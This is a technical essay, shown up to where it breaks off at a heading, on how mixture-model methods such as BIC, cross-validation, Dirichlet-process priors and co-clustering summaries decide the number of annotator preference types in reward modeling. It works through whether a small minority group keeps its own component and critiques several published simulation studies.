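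*Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models via Variational Approximation* describes the correct formula, which replaces $p/2$ with a number called the real log canonical threshold. This number can be far smaller than $p/2$ because the data don't constrain a component's 80 reward parameters when its weight is near zero. With a uniform prior on the mixing weights, an unneeded component lowers the log marginal likelihood by at most about $\tfrac12 \ln 1000 = 3.5$ nats, whereas BIC subtracts 280.

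BIC can therefore greatly overstate the case against an extra component. In the last row of the table it favors the merger by 89 nats, but the log marginal likelihoods of two and three components could differ by only a few nats. The correct penalty depends on the true number of components, which the developer is trying to find. Drton and Plummer's singular BIC handles this circularity by solving a system of equations that covers all the candidate models.

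The derivation also helps us choose $n$. The penalty for each parameter reflects how precisely the data determine it, and only C's 2,500 comparisons provide information about C's reward. Using 2,500 for the 80 reward parameters and 1,000 for the mixing weight gives a penalty of 316 nats, slightly below the gain. But BIC also ignores a constant for each parameter. If that constant were half a nat for each of the 80 reward parameters, the total would be 40 nats, enough to reverse the result.

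Despite its faulty derivation, BIC is consistent for many mixtures, meaning that the chance of picking the true number of components approaches one as the data grow. *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025) proves that BIC is consistent and AIC is not for regressions on panel data, which contain repeated observations of the same units, much like repeated comparisons by the same annotators. Leroux showed in 1992 that penalized likelihood doesn't underestimate the number of components in the long run. Keribin gave conditions for full consistency in 2000, but according to the 2025 paper, one of them fails when the fitted mixture has moderately more components than the true one.

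Many penalties other than BIC's are consistent. *Consistent order estimation and minimal penalties* (2010) proves that a penalty is consistent if it grows faster than $\ln \ln n$ and slower than $n$, but that a small enough multiple of $\ln \ln n$ is not. Replacing $\ln n$ in BIC with $(\ln \ln n)^2$ gives a penalty that grows at an allowed rate. In the running example, the penalty would then be 230 nats at $n$ = 50,000, and C would get its own component. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves that there is no smallest consistent penalty, so a developer can't choose a penalty by taking the smallest one.

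These theorems also assume that a true, finite number of components exists. If preferences vary continuously within A, more data will justify finer divisions of A, so the selected K will keep rising.

### Holding out comparisons or whole annotators

Held-out likelihood needs no penalty formula, but developers usually report it as an average over all comparisons. Averaged this way, the gain of 349 nats is only 0.007 nats per comparison. A coin flip scores −0.693 nats per comparison, so the gain is about 1 percent of that magnitude.

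With 10,000 test comparisons, each model's average score has a standard error of about 0.005 nats. If the developer reported each score with its own standard error, two mixtures whose scores differ by 0.007 nats would look tied. Averaging the difference between the two models' scores on each comparison removes most of this noise, because the models make nearly the same predictions for A and B.

The developer can hold out some comparisons from every annotator or all comparisons from some annotators. The first option measures how well the mixture predicts further choices by annotators in the training data. Suppose each annotator contributes 40 comparisons to training and 10 to testing. We can usually identify C's members from 40 comparisons, so uncertainty about membership reduces the held-out log-likelihood only slightly. Estimating the 80 parameters of C's component from 2,000 comparisons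 reduces it by about 0.02 nats per test comparison. This leaves a gain of about 0.18 nats on C's choices, or 0.009 averaged over everyone.

Holding out whole annotators measures how well the mixture predicts new people. The test score is the log-probability of all 50 of a person's choices, so it fully reflects uncertainty about which type the person belongs to. Most of the gain from giving C its own component comes from the later choices. For a new annotator's first choice, the mixture can only predict the population's average, which a component shared by B and C can already match on the pair where they differ. If a chatbot will get only one or two choices from each user, a separate component for C will improve its predictions little.

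The number of C's members in the test set also varies by chance. A random fifth of the 1,000 annotators contains 10 members of C on average, but usually anywhere from 5 to 15. In the simple calculation, each of them adds 7.9 nats to the gain, and the 70 or so members of B together subtract about 9. The total gain therefore usually ranges from about 30 to 109 nats.

Five-fold cross-validation tests every annotator once, so all 50 members of C contribute to the held-out likelihood. But if bad starting points cause EM to miss C in two of the five fits, those folds show no gain from the extra component. The developer may then conclude that K is too high when the problem was the fitting.

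### Scores for each group

If the developer knew who belonged to C, they could average the score over C's members alone. Giving C its own component would raise that average by about 0.2 nats, nearly 30 times the change in the overall average. A worst-group score uses only the lowest group average for each K.

The worst-group score can still fail to reflect better modeling of C if the groups differ in how predictable they are. When B's members split evenly, no model can score above −0.693 on their choices. C's members also score about −0.69 when the mixture treats them as members of B, and −0.50 when they have their own component. Adding that component leaves the worst-group score at about −0.69, because B still scores that low. A better measure is each group's shortfall from its own best possible score, which falls from 0.19 to zero for C when the component is added. But estimating that best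 score requires training a separate model on C's data.

Both measures require group labels, which a developer with real annotators doesn't have. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest tuning K on extensive preference data from a small set of diverse users, but a small set may contain nobody from C. Using the fitted components as the groups doesn't help either, because B and C share a component at K = 2, and its average mostly reflects B's choices.

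A developer could instead look for the annotators whom the mixture predicts worst, but these may just be careless. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) try to tell minorities from careless annotators without labels or a preset number of clusters. Everyone judges the same pairs, and the method looks for the main pattern of agreement in their choices. Annotators who agree with the majority get positive weights, those who choose at random get weights near zero, and those who consistently choose the opposite get negative weights. The method assumes that most annotators share one reward. The simulated crowds had at most 15 members, so a 5 percent group would have less than one member on average.

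### Counting the parameters of a neural reward model

The penalties of AIC and BIC make little sense for large neural networks. Chidambaram and colleagues train a copy of Mistral 7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, for each component, so AIC would subtract about 7 billion nats per component. Treating every choice as a coin flip gives the 50,000 comparisons a log-likelihood of −34,657, and no model can exceed zero, so a second component can add at most 34,657 nats. Whatever the annotators chose, AIC would reject a second component with more than 34,657 parameters, and BIC with $n$ = 1,000 would reject one with more than about 10,000.

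Sharing most of the network among the components reduces the number of parameters but may not solve the problem. If the components differ only in a final layer of 4,096 weights, AIC's penalty for C's component is 4,097 nats, while adding the component raises the log-likelihood by only 349 nats.

The nominal parameter count is too high because short training and regularization keep a network from using all of its parameters freely. By AIC's reasoning, the log-likelihood on the training data should exceed the log-likelihood on an equal amount of new data by about $p$. A gap of 0.002 nats per comparison over 50,000 comparisons would imply about 100 effective parameters. But a developer who measures this gap already has held-out data and can use them to compare the mixtures directly.

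For some preference models, it isn't clear how many parameters to count. *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues, 2014) clusters annotators by their rankings. Each cluster has a consensus ranking and one number that sets how closely its members follow it. A consensus ranking of 10 items is one of 3.6 million possible orders, not a set of adjustable numbers. Under the paper's uniform prior, having to learn the consensus ranking lowers the log marginal likelihood by at most $\ln(10!) \approx 15.1$ nats, however much data there is. A small group therefore needs much less evidence to justify its own consensus ranking than to justify its own 80-feature reward.

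### Leaving the mixing distribution open

Nonparametric maximum likelihood avoids choosing K by searching over all possible distributions of preferences. Li, Zhang and Bing (2026), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions*, study this approach for linear rewards. If $d$ is the difference in features between two responses and $G$ is the distribution of preferences $\beta$ in the population, the probability of choosing the first response is

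$$p_G(d) = \int \sigma(\beta^\top d)\, dG(\beta).$$

An ordinary mixture is the special case in which $G$ consists of K points, each with a mixing weight. Kiefer and Wolfowitz introduced the general idea in 1956. Although $G$ can have any shape, some best fit to $n$ observations has at most $n+1$ points. The log-likelihood is concave in $G$, so any local maximum in a search over whole distributions is also a global maximum.

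A computer has to represent $G$ by a limited number of movable points, or particles, and the problem is no longer concave in terms of their positions. The algorithm of Li and colleagues starts with particles at random positions within a fixed distance of zero. Without this limit, the best fit might require points infinitely far away. The algorithm then alternates between moving all the particles in directions that improve the fit and recomputing their best weights exactly.

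Li and colleagues don't scale a particle's movement by its weight, which matters for small groups. In an ordinary gradient step, a particle with 5 percent of the weight would move 12 times more slowly than one with 60 percent, given the same slope. Without that scaling, even a particle with no weight keeps moving and can gain weight later if it reaches a useful position. They prove that with enough particles the likelihood converges to its maximum for any dataset, with high probability over the random start, but the proof doesn't give a practical number of particles.

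The statistical guarantees are weaker for reward models with many features. For $d$ features and preferences within a fixed range, the bound on the squared error of the estimated choice probabilities is proportional to $(\ln n)^{d+1}/n$. With 80 features and 50,000 observations, this expression is about $10^{79}$, so the bound is uninformative. The stronger guarantees require a minimum mixing weight, a minimum distance between types and no pair of opposite types. Li and colleagues note that the bounds may deteriorate as the minimum weight or distance approaches zero, and a small minority type has a weight close to zero.

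In simulations with eight true types and 20,000 observations, cross-validation used held-out likelihood to choose the number of particles from options between 2 and 64. It selected more than eight particles in 47 of 50 runs with three features and in 46 of 50 with 50 features. Adding particles generally reduced prediction error, with diminishing gains. A K that predicts well on held-out data can therefore exceed the number of preference types.

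Using too few components did more harm than using too many. Li and colleagues also ran EM with K fixed at six while varying the true number of types from 2 to 20. With six or fewer true types, the fixed-K model predicted about as well as EM with the correct K, but its errors grew steadily as the number rose above six. Their own method, with 64 particles, performed about as well as EM with the correct K. These comparisons measured error in average choice probabilities, so they don't show whether either method recovered the smallest types.

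The theory also assumes each observation comes from a newly drawn person, which discards the information in repeated choices. To use annotator identities, a developer would replace $\sigma(\beta^\top d)$ with the joint probability of an annotator's 50 choices. The log-likelihood would remain concave in $G$, and a best fit to 1,000 annotators would need at most 1,001 points. Li and colleagues cite a 2014 method by Lesperance, Saab and Neuhaus for repeated yes-or-no responses, but it lets only an intercept and one slope vary between people.

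Even a good estimate of $G$ doesn't divide annotators into types. C's 5 percent could be spread over several nearby points, some of which also represent members of B. To train one reward function per type, the developer has to decide which points to group together, and may still merge C into a larger type.

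## Dirichlet-process priors and the number of types

A Dirichlet-process mixture also leaves the number of types open, but it starts from a prior over ways of dividing the annotators among components. The fit then determines how many components have at least one annotator. The developer no longer sets K, but has to set a concentration parameter, $\alpha$, and a prior over reward functions. Both affect whether group C gets its own component.

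### The assignment rule

Imagine that the annotators arrive one at a time. The first one opens a component. Each later annotator joins an existing component with probability proportional to its current size, or opens a new one with probability proportional to $\alpha$. For the $n$-th annotator, when component $k$ has $n_k$ members,

$$P(\text{join } k) = \frac{n_k}{n-1+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{open a new one}) = \frac{\alpha}{n-1+\alpha}.$$

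Statisticians call this the Chinese restaurant process. Each new component draws its reward function from the prior over rewards. The probability of the final division doesn't depend on the order in which annotators arrive, so we can treat any annotator as the last to arrive.

The expected number of components before any data is the sum of everyone's chance of opening one. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, give it as

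$$\mathbb{E}(\text{components}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + i - 1}.$$

The expected number of components under the prior is about 7.5 for 1,000 annotators and $\alpha = 1$, and about 1.13 for 100 annotators and $\alpha = 0.025$. Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026) used the second setting for simulated rankings in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*. At $\alpha = 1$, having ten times as many annotators adds only about 2.3 components.

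The prior favors very uneven component sizes. If 1,000 annotators occupy exactly two components, the prior probability of sizes $a$ and $1000-a$ is proportional to $1/(a(1000-a))$, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The smaller component has 50 or fewer members 61 percent of the time, and a single member 13 percent of the time. The prior therefore readily allows small groups, but it gives a low probability to starting a new one.

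Suppose that all of C is in B's component and that $\alpha = 1$. The prior odds against a given member of C opening a new component are 999 to 1. If the only alternative is staying in B's component, which has 399 other members, the odds are 399 to 1, or 6.0 nats. If the other 49 members of C already had their own component, the odds against joining it would be about 19 to 1, or about 7 to 1 (2.0 nats) if the only alternative were B's component.

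A developer who expects about three types could set $\alpha = 0.28$, which gives an expected three components for 1,000 annotators. This raises the odds against an annotator leaving B's component to start a new one from 399:1 to about 1,400:1.

### One pass of the sampler

A Gibbs sampler explores the possible divisions by reassigning annotators one at a time. Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, describe a standard version, which does the following for each annotator:

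1. Remove the annotator from their component, and delete the component if it is now empty.
2. For each remaining component, multiply its size by the probability of the annotator's choices, given the choices of its current members.
3. For a new component, multiply $\alpha$ by the marginal likelihood of the annotator's choices.
4. Pick one of these options at random, with probabilities proportional to the products.

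The marginal likelihood is the probability of the choices averaged over the prior on rewards, $H$:

$$m_i = \int \prod_{j=1}^{50} \sigma\big(r(x_{ij}, y^{+}_{ij}) - r(x_{ij}, y^{-}_{ij})\big)\, dH(r).$$

A new component has no members to learn from, so its predictions are vague. The Mallows model of Zuccato and colleagues is an extreme case, because a new component gives every ranking of $n$ items a marginal likelihood of exactly $1/n!$, no better than a random guess. The sampler is therefore likely to assign an annotator to a new component only if the existing components give that annotator's ranking a probability far enough below $1/n!$ to offset the prior odds. With Bradley-Terry rewards, the marginal likelihood has no such simple formula, so samplers often approximate it using reward functions drawn at random from the prior.

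How much a component has to learn makes a big difference to C. Suppose the 50 comparisons cover several topics, and a component learns how often its members choose the more detailed answer on each topic, starting from a uniform prior. A member of C chose the detailed answer 40 times out of 50, spread as evenly as possible over the topics, while B's members split evenly. The table gives this person's odds at $\alpha = 1$, compared with B's component and ignoring A's.

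| Topics | Opening a component for C | Joining it as the second member | Joining it as the 50th member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 against | 3.5 to 1 for | 2,100 to 1 for |
| 10 | 1,700 to 1 against | 4 to 1 against | 1,900 to 1 for |
| 50 | 3,200 to 1 against | 110 to 1 against | 1,300 to 1 for |

Once most of C's members have their own component, the others will almost certainly join it, but starting one is difficult. With ten topics, one of the 50 members will open a component about once in every 30 passes, and another member will probably join before the first one's next turn. With 50 topics, the first member usually stays alone and then returns to B's component. A run of many thousands of passes may still find C, but Miller and Harrison note that samplers of this kind are slow to create or destroy large clusters. They recommend adding split-merge moves, which reassign many people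 at once.

Given enough passes, the starting problem disappears and only the posterior probabilities of the two arrangements matter. At $\alpha = 1$, the prior favors leaving C with B by

$$\ln \frac{399!}{349!\;49!} \approx 152 \text{ nats}.$$

This is nearly the same as the 151 nats that C lost to uncertain membership in the earlier likelihood calculation. C's better fit gains 500 nats. The marginal likelihood also penalizes not knowing C's reward in advance, and BIC approximates this penalty as about 313 nats for 80 features and C's 2,500 comparisons. That leaves about 35 nats in favor of a separate component.

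The prior over rewards can matter much more here than the concentration parameter. Reducing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.025 lowers the log odds of C having its own component by only 3.7 nats. Doubling the width of an already wide prior on each of the 80 features lowers them by about 55 nats, which is enough to put C back with B. A developer might choose a very wide prior to avoid making assumptions about people's preferences, and unintentionally make new components much harder to justify.

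### Why the number of components does not settle

Miller and Harrison (2013) prove, in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, that even if the population has a fixed number of types, the posterior probability of that number does not converge to one as the number of annotators grows.

The theorem assumes a fixed $\alpha$ and covers a wide range of component models, including discrete ones in which at least one outcome is possible under every parameter value. A Bradley-Terry model of a person's 50 choices meets this condition, because every pattern of choices has nonzero probability under every reward.

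A population with a single type shows why this happens. Under the assignment rule, the prior weight of putting all $n$ annotators in one cluster is proportional to $\alpha\,(n-1)!$. The weight of putting one particular annotator in a separate cluster is $\alpha^2 (n-2)!$, which is smaller by a factor of about $n/\alpha$. But any of the $n$ annotators could be the one separated, so the combined weight of these arrangements is about $\alpha$ times that of the correct single cluster.

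The data don't remove this effect. Annotators with typical choices fit better with everyone else, while those with unusual choices fit better alone. How much better a person fits alone depends on the ratio of the marginal likelihood of their choices to the true probability of those choices. This ratio averages exactly one over the population, because the marginal likelihoods of all possible patterns add up to one. So on average, the arrangements with one person apart together keep about $\alpha$ times the weight of the correct arrangement, whether there are a thousand annotators or a million.

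*A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) works through a case where the data are numbers instead of annotators' choices. All the observations come from one standard normal distribution. The model uses normal components with variance 1, a standard normal prior on their means, and $\alpha = 1$. The divisions that put a single observation in its own component are enough to make the odds of two components against one eventually at least $1/(2\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.35. The posterior probability of one component, the correct number, therefore can't settle above about 74 percent.

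The argument extends to divisions that set apart two observations, three observations and so on. A group of size $k$ contributes about $1/(2k)$, and the sum of these terms grows without limit, so the posterior probability of there being only one component falls to zero.

Miller and Harrison regard this as a misuse of Dirichlet processes, not a defect in them. The prior assumes infinitely many types, of which any dataset contains only some, so it is the wrong prior for a population with three types. The estimated distribution of the data can still converge to the true one, because extra components with tiny weights hardly change it.

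### Pruning and real minorities

The extra components are typically very small. When Miller and Harrison simulated data with four true components, a typical result had four large clusters and two tiny ones. Many researchers leave the tiny clusters out of the count. This often gives a more sensible number, but Miller and Harrison object that it abandons the model and that it isn't clear what model would justify the procedure.

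A minimum component size could also remove C. Suppose a developer deletes every component with less than 5 percent of the annotators. In the earlier calculation with 50 comparisons per person, C's component contained 48 of C's members and one of B's. Its 49 people are one short of the cutoff, so the developer would delete a component that matched C almost perfectly.

Miller and Harrison's motivating example also involves a real minority. Biologists sampled 216 impalas from two subspecies, one abundant and the other reduced by drought, poaching and competition with people and livestock. Researchers later used the same data to demonstrate software that estimates the number of populations with a Dirichlet process. Miller and Harrison point out that officials may use such studies to make conservation decisions, in which case deleting a small cluster could lead them to overlook the animals that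 most need protection.

Persistence is a better test of whether a cluster is real than size. Zuccato and colleagues recommend checking how long each cluster lasts during sampling, because one that survives many passes is more likely to be real. Chance clusters of one or two people tend to appear and disappear, while 49 people with the same distinctive preferences would stay grouped together. But a persistent cluster isn't necessarily a preference type, since its members could all have misread the instructions in the same way.

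### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to put a prior on K itself. The resulting model is a mixture of finite mixtures, in which the population has an unknown but finite number of types. Nobile showed in 1994 that the posterior on K converges to the true number of types for almost all parameter values, if the component model is correct and different mixtures produce different data distributions.

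This model has a similar assignment rule. An annotator joins an existing component with probability proportional to its size plus a constant $\gamma$, and the weight for opening a new one depends on the prior on K and on the number of annotators and components so far. The resulting component sizes are much more even. With $\gamma = 1$ and 1,000 annotators in two components, every split is equally likely, so the smaller component has 50 members or fewer only 10 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent under a Dirichlet process. Miller and Harrison say that these models disfavor very small clusters.

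This has only a small effect on the final answer for C. With the geometric prior on K that Miller and Harrison used in a simulation (each extra component is 0.9 times as likely as the last), the prior odds for separating C from B are only 1.4 nats lower than under a Dirichlet process with $\alpha = 1$. But moving the first person out of B's component is far harder. The weight for opening a third component is about 0.005 instead of 1, so the prior odds against the move rise from 399:1 to about 74,000:1. A sampler that moves one person at a time could run for a very long time without finding C, which makes split-merge moves more important here.

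Another remedy keeps the Dirichlet process but learns $\alpha$ from the data. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* that a prior on $\alpha$ can make the inferred number of components converge to the true number in cases where every fixed $\alpha$ fails. As the data grow, the posterior for $\alpha$ moves towards zero, which gradually removes the advantage of extra components.

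The average $\alpha$ falls slowly as annotators are added. With three occupied components and a prior that is flat near zero, it is roughly 0.4 for 1,000 annotators and about 0.2 for a million. The proof also requires components that are zero outside a bounded range and don't overlap. Bradley-Terry components always overlap, since someone from B could make the same 50 choices as someone from C.

Ascolani and colleagues also show, under milder conditions, that the posterior probability of having too few components goes to zero. So with unlimited data, this kind of model risks having too many components, while absorption arises from limited data or incomplete sampling.

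A simulation by Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*, shows how much a fixed concentration parameter can affect the number of occupied components. They fitted a related model with at most ten components to data from three well-separated normal distributions. With the parameter set to 1 per component, the average number of occupied components rose from 4.9 for 20 observations to 8.7 for 20,000. With 0.01 per component, it stayed close to three. The smallest true cluster had 20 percent of the data, so the simulation doesn't show whether the lower setting would also preserve a 5 percent group.

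Another option is to correct the divisions after sampling. Guha and colleagues' Merge-Truncate-Merge algorithm combines components that are close together and removes those with too little weight. Unlike ordinary pruning, it has been proven to converge to the true number of components. Alamichel and colleagues extend the proof to more models.

The algorithm requires the rate at which the estimated mixture approaches the true one. For the models in the simulation, this rate is $(\ln n/n)^{1/4}$, which is 0.29 for 1,000 observations and still 0.06 for a million. The user must also choose a constant $c$ that multiplies the rate, with no explicit guideline for doing so. In the simulation, some value of $c$ gave three components at every sample size, but small values left extra clusters and large ones removed every cluster. Alamichel and colleagues suggest trying many values and looking for a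 range over which the number of components stays the same. Here too, a small group may disappear before $c$ is large enough to reach this range.

Chaumeny and colleagues conclude from simulations and gene expression data that Dirichlet processes overestimate the number of clusters in ordinary samples, but only to a limited degree, and that a suitable summary of the posterior samples may correct this. They see strong reasons to prefer mixtures of finite mixtures, though the two models often give very similar results in practice. A wrong component model causes much larger errors.

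### When people of one type differ

These guarantees all assume that the component model is exactly right, but people of one type are unlikely to share exactly the same reward function. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that even the slightest error in the component model can make the estimate diverge, with the posterior probability of any particular finite number of components going to zero as the data grow. This happens even with a prior on K, which solves the problem when the component model is right.

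As with penalized likelihood, continuous variation within A, for example in taste for humor, will justify more components as the data grow. If everyone judges the same 50 pairs, only finitely many patterns of choices are possible, so some finite mixture may eventually fit perfectly. But that mixture could still have far more components than the number of types people would recognize.

Extra components don't mean that C will disappear, since the model may split A into six components and still give C its own. Chaumeny and colleagues found that clusters from wrong models were often still interpretable, even when the models considerably overestimated the number of clusters. Alamichel and colleagues also mention "coarsened" posteriors, a method by Miller and Dunson that tolerates small differences between the model and the data.

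### The Pitman-Yor process

A developer who wants more small groups could use a Pitman-Yor process, which adds a discount $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 to the Dirichlet process. An annotator joins a component with probability proportional to its size minus $\sigma$, or opens a new one with probability proportional to $\alpha + \sigma t$, where $t$ is the current number of components, so each new component makes another more likely. Setting $\sigma = 0$ gives the Dirichlet process.

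For 1,000 annotators, a Pitman–Yor prior with $\alpha = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.25$ gives about 21 expected components, compared with 7.5 under a Dirichlet process with the same $\alpha$. The expected number grows roughly as $n^{0.25}$, reaching 40 for 10,000 annotators. This prior suits a population with a few common preferences and a long tail of rare ones.

But it does little for C. The odds against leaving B's component to open a new one fall from 399:1 to 266:1, a gain of 0.4 nats. The odds against joining C's component as its 50th member remain about 7:1. Most of the extra components are much smaller than C, so C becomes harder to distinguish from chance clusters. The inconsistency theorem also applies to Pitman-Yor processes, and Alamichel and colleagues extend it to a broader family called Gibbs-type processes.

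### From many divisions to one

After thousands of passes, the developer has thousands of different divisions of the annotators. They can't simply average the component labels, because component 3 in one pass may be component 7 in another, and components appear and disappear. The usual solution is a co-clustering matrix, which records for each pair of annotators $i$ and $k$ how often they shared a component:

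$$P_{ik} = \frac{\text{passes in which } i \text{ and } k \text{ share a component}}{\text{passes kept}}.$$

The developer discards the passes made before the sampler has settled. Each entry in the matrix is the share of the remaining passes in which two annotators were in the same cluster, so the cluster labels don't matter. An annotator who was alone in a tenth of those passes and with cluster A in the rest has entries of about 0.9 with A's members, so using the matrix also removes many of the clusters that appear by chance.

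To get one division from the matrix, the developer chooses a loss function and looks for the division with the lowest expected loss. Binder's loss counts the pairs that one division puts together and the other keeps apart. For a proposed division, its expected value is

$$\sum_{i<k} \big|\mathbf{1}(i \text{ and } k \text{ together}) - P_{ik}\big|,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the division puts the pair together and 0 otherwise. Zuccato and colleagues instead use variation of information, which measures how much one division reveals about another. They minimize an approximation that needs only the co-clustering matrix.

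This step can remove C even when the sampler has found it. Suppose that C has its own component in 40 percent of the passes and shares B's in the other 60 percent. Each of the 17,500 pairs with one member from B and one from C then has an entry of 0.6. Keeping the groups together adds $17{,}500 \times 0.4 = 7{,}000$ to the expected loss, and separating them adds 10,500. The final division therefore puts C with B, and it does not show that the posterior gave C a 40 percent chance of being separate.

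Binder's loss can also penalize the two kinds of error differently. If wrongly joining two people counts twice as much as wrongly separating them, keeping C with B gives a loss of 14,000 and separating them still gives 10,500, so C gets its own cluster. Any ratio above 1.5 has this effect. Chaumeny and colleagues set the two penalties equal, but cite work by Dahl and colleagues showing that the ratio can significantly change the number of clusters.

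Even then, C's estimated preferences may be wrong. To estimate a cluster's consensus ranking, Zuccato and colleagues go back through the passes and collect the ranking of the component each member was in at the time. If C's members spent 60 percent of the passes in B's component, most of the rankings collected for C would come from the component it shared with B.

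## Experiments with planted groups

Chakraborty et al., Chidambaram et al., Chhan et al. and Zuccato et al. all tested their methods on simulated annotators with planted groups. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) instead simulated 200 people, each with a different reward function, so any clustering with a small K had to group people with different preferences.

| Study | Planted groups | Comparisons per annotator | Source of K | What the test measured |
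|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues, single reward | two, from 1:1 to 10:1 | not in the main text | K = 1 | accuracy on each group's choices |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, clustering | 30 and 30 users | not in the main text | set to the true number, 2 | assignment and the final chatbot |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, countries | 15, 20, 30 and 35% | 32 | tuned to 4 on data from every group | best component for each group; regret |
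| Chidambaram and colleagues, personalities | 30, 30 and 40% | 1 | tuned to 4 on data from every group | best component for each group; regret |
| Chhan and colleagues | 110 and 40 users | every pair (100 in a smaller test) | BIC | assignment and each group's labels |
| Zuccato and colleagues | 50, 25 and 25 users | top 8 of 30 items, or 30 pairs, on average | Dirichlet process or elbow rule | number of groups and assignment |
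| Aouad and colleagues | none (200 individuals) | 5 | tried 1, 2, 3 and 5 | error in the population's average reward |

The smallest group that a clustering method had to find in these tests was 15 percent of the annotators, or 14.5 percent in one extra dataset by Zuccato and colleagues. The test with a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority had a smaller minority, 9 percent, but it used a single reward model and did not cluster annotators.

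### One reward at different ratios

In the single-reward test by Chakraborty and colleagues, accuracy for the minority fell from 70.4 to 42 percent. Most of that drop had already happened at a majority-to-minority ratio of 2:1, where accuracy was 48.8 percent. At 6:1, it was 45.2 percent.

All the accuracies are multiples of 0.4 percentage points, which is consistent with 250 test comparisons per group. The standard error would then be about 3 points. The drop between 1:1 and 2:1 is far larger than that, but chance could explain part of the later decline.

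An early drop makes sense because accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward. Suppose 80 percent of the larger group choose one response and 80 percent of the smaller group choose the other. Overall, 60 percent of annotators choose the larger group's favorite when the group sizes are 2:1, and 75 percent do at 10:1. A single reward model ranks that response first in both cases, so it mispredicts most of the minority's choices even when the minority is a third of the population.

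Chakraborty and colleagues also tested an 80/20 split with GPT-2, a small language model, on film reviews. The larger group wanted positive reviews of any length, and the smaller group wanted short reviews of any sentiment. With a single reward, the model learned to write positive reviews but not short ones.

These two preferences don't conflict, so the pooled data should still slightly favor short reviews. If two reviews differ only in length, everyone in the smaller group and half of the larger group choose the shorter one, which is 60 percent in total. If they differ only in sentiment, 90 percent choose the more positive one. A Bradley-Terry model converts these shares into reward gaps of 0.41 for length and 2.20 for sentiment. The reward still reflects the minority's preference, but that preference is about five times weaker than the majority's and can easily have little effect on further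 training.

The MaxMin method, which trains the model for whichever group currently fares worst, produced reviews that were both positive and short. This result is evidence about how well the final model served the minority, but the test was a favorable case because one review can satisfy both groups completely.

### Two equal groups

Chakraborty and colleagues tested clustering on two equal groups of 40 simulated users, with 30 users from each group in the training data. EM placed every user correctly, and the results were similar on all three datasets.

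This test uses equal groups, so it avoids the difficulties that a small group creates. The algorithm leaves out the mixing weights, which is harmless when the groups are equal. If one group were ten times larger than the other, the correct calculation would require 2.3 nats of extra evidence before placing someone in the smaller group.

Equal groups also make a good starting point more likely. If each of two components started from a randomly chosen user, the chance of getting one user from each group would be 51 percent with groups of 30 and 30 users, but only 17 percent with groups of 60 and 6.

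The comparison of final chatbots has a similar limitation. Judged by the minority's preferences, chatbots trained with a single reward model on 10:1 data won 45 to 46 percent of comparisons with the untuned model in all three datasets, while MaxMin chatbots won 56 to 60 percent. But the MaxMin chatbots learned from groups of equal size, so part of their advantage may come from more balanced data.

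The fairer comparison is with a single reward trained at 1:1. MaxMin's advantage over that baseline for the second group is 8 points in one dataset and 2 and 3 points in the others. With 50 test prompts, a difference of 2 or 3 points is one or two prompts.

### Four countries

Chidambaram and colleagues tested groups of unequal size. They simulated 1,500 people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, using national polling data on politics, religion and economics. For each person, they drew answers to 32 questions at random from the country's distribution and used a random alternative to each answer as the rejected response.

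On a question about using the army against drug traffickers, a simulated Mexican answers "support" with probability 84 percent, "oppose" with 13 percent, and refuses or doesn't know with 3 percent. In records that compare "support" with "oppose", "support" wins $84/(84+13) = 87$ percent of the time. Win rates computed this way exactly follow a Bradley-Terry model in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of its share. The simulation thus gives everyone in a country the same reward function, as the mixture model assumes.

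The British group's small size alone is not a serious obstacle. It has 225 people and 7,200 comparisons, nearly three times as many as group C in the running example. To outweigh Pakistan's larger mixing weight, a British person's choices need to supply $\ln(35/15) = 0.85$ nats of evidence, or less than 0.03 nats per comparison.

The table shows accuracy on each country's choices. The EM row uses whichever of the four fitted models has the highest average reward margin for that country, and the last row uses models trained with the true country labels.

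| Model | Britain, 15% | Indonesia, 20% | Mexico, 30% | Pakistan, 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| EM | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| True labels | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 |

EM raises accuracy for Britain by 2.9 points but lowers it for Indonesia, the second-smallest group, by 1.7. Differences this small could easily be noise. If each accuracy was measured on 256 test comparisons, the number of evaluation examples the paper lists, its standard error would be nearly 3 points.

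EM also had little room to improve on the single model, since even knowing exactly who was British raised accuracy by only 2.2 points. The countries apparently agreed on enough questions, or answered unpredictably enough, that one model did almost as well as four. In the GPT-4 simulation, by contrast, a single reward did worse than guessing on the minority's preferences.

The reward margins improved more clearly. For Britain, the margin was 0.61 with a single model, 0.73 with true labels and 0.85 with EM. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM beat the true labels by finding structure within the countries, but everyone in a simulated country draws from the same answer distributions, so there are no subgroups to find.

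Other explanations seem more likely. A model can increase its margins by becoming more confident, without ranking more pairs correctly. Each country's EM result also came from the best of four models, while its K-means baseline came from the best of two.

None of these measures shows how many British people were assigned to the same component. This matters for the regret results because they refer to the fitted components. The combined chatbot had regrets of 0, 0, 1.73 and 0. Chidambaram and colleagues attribute the 1.73 to Mexico and the zeros to the other three countries, which assumes that each component matches one country.

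### Three personalities

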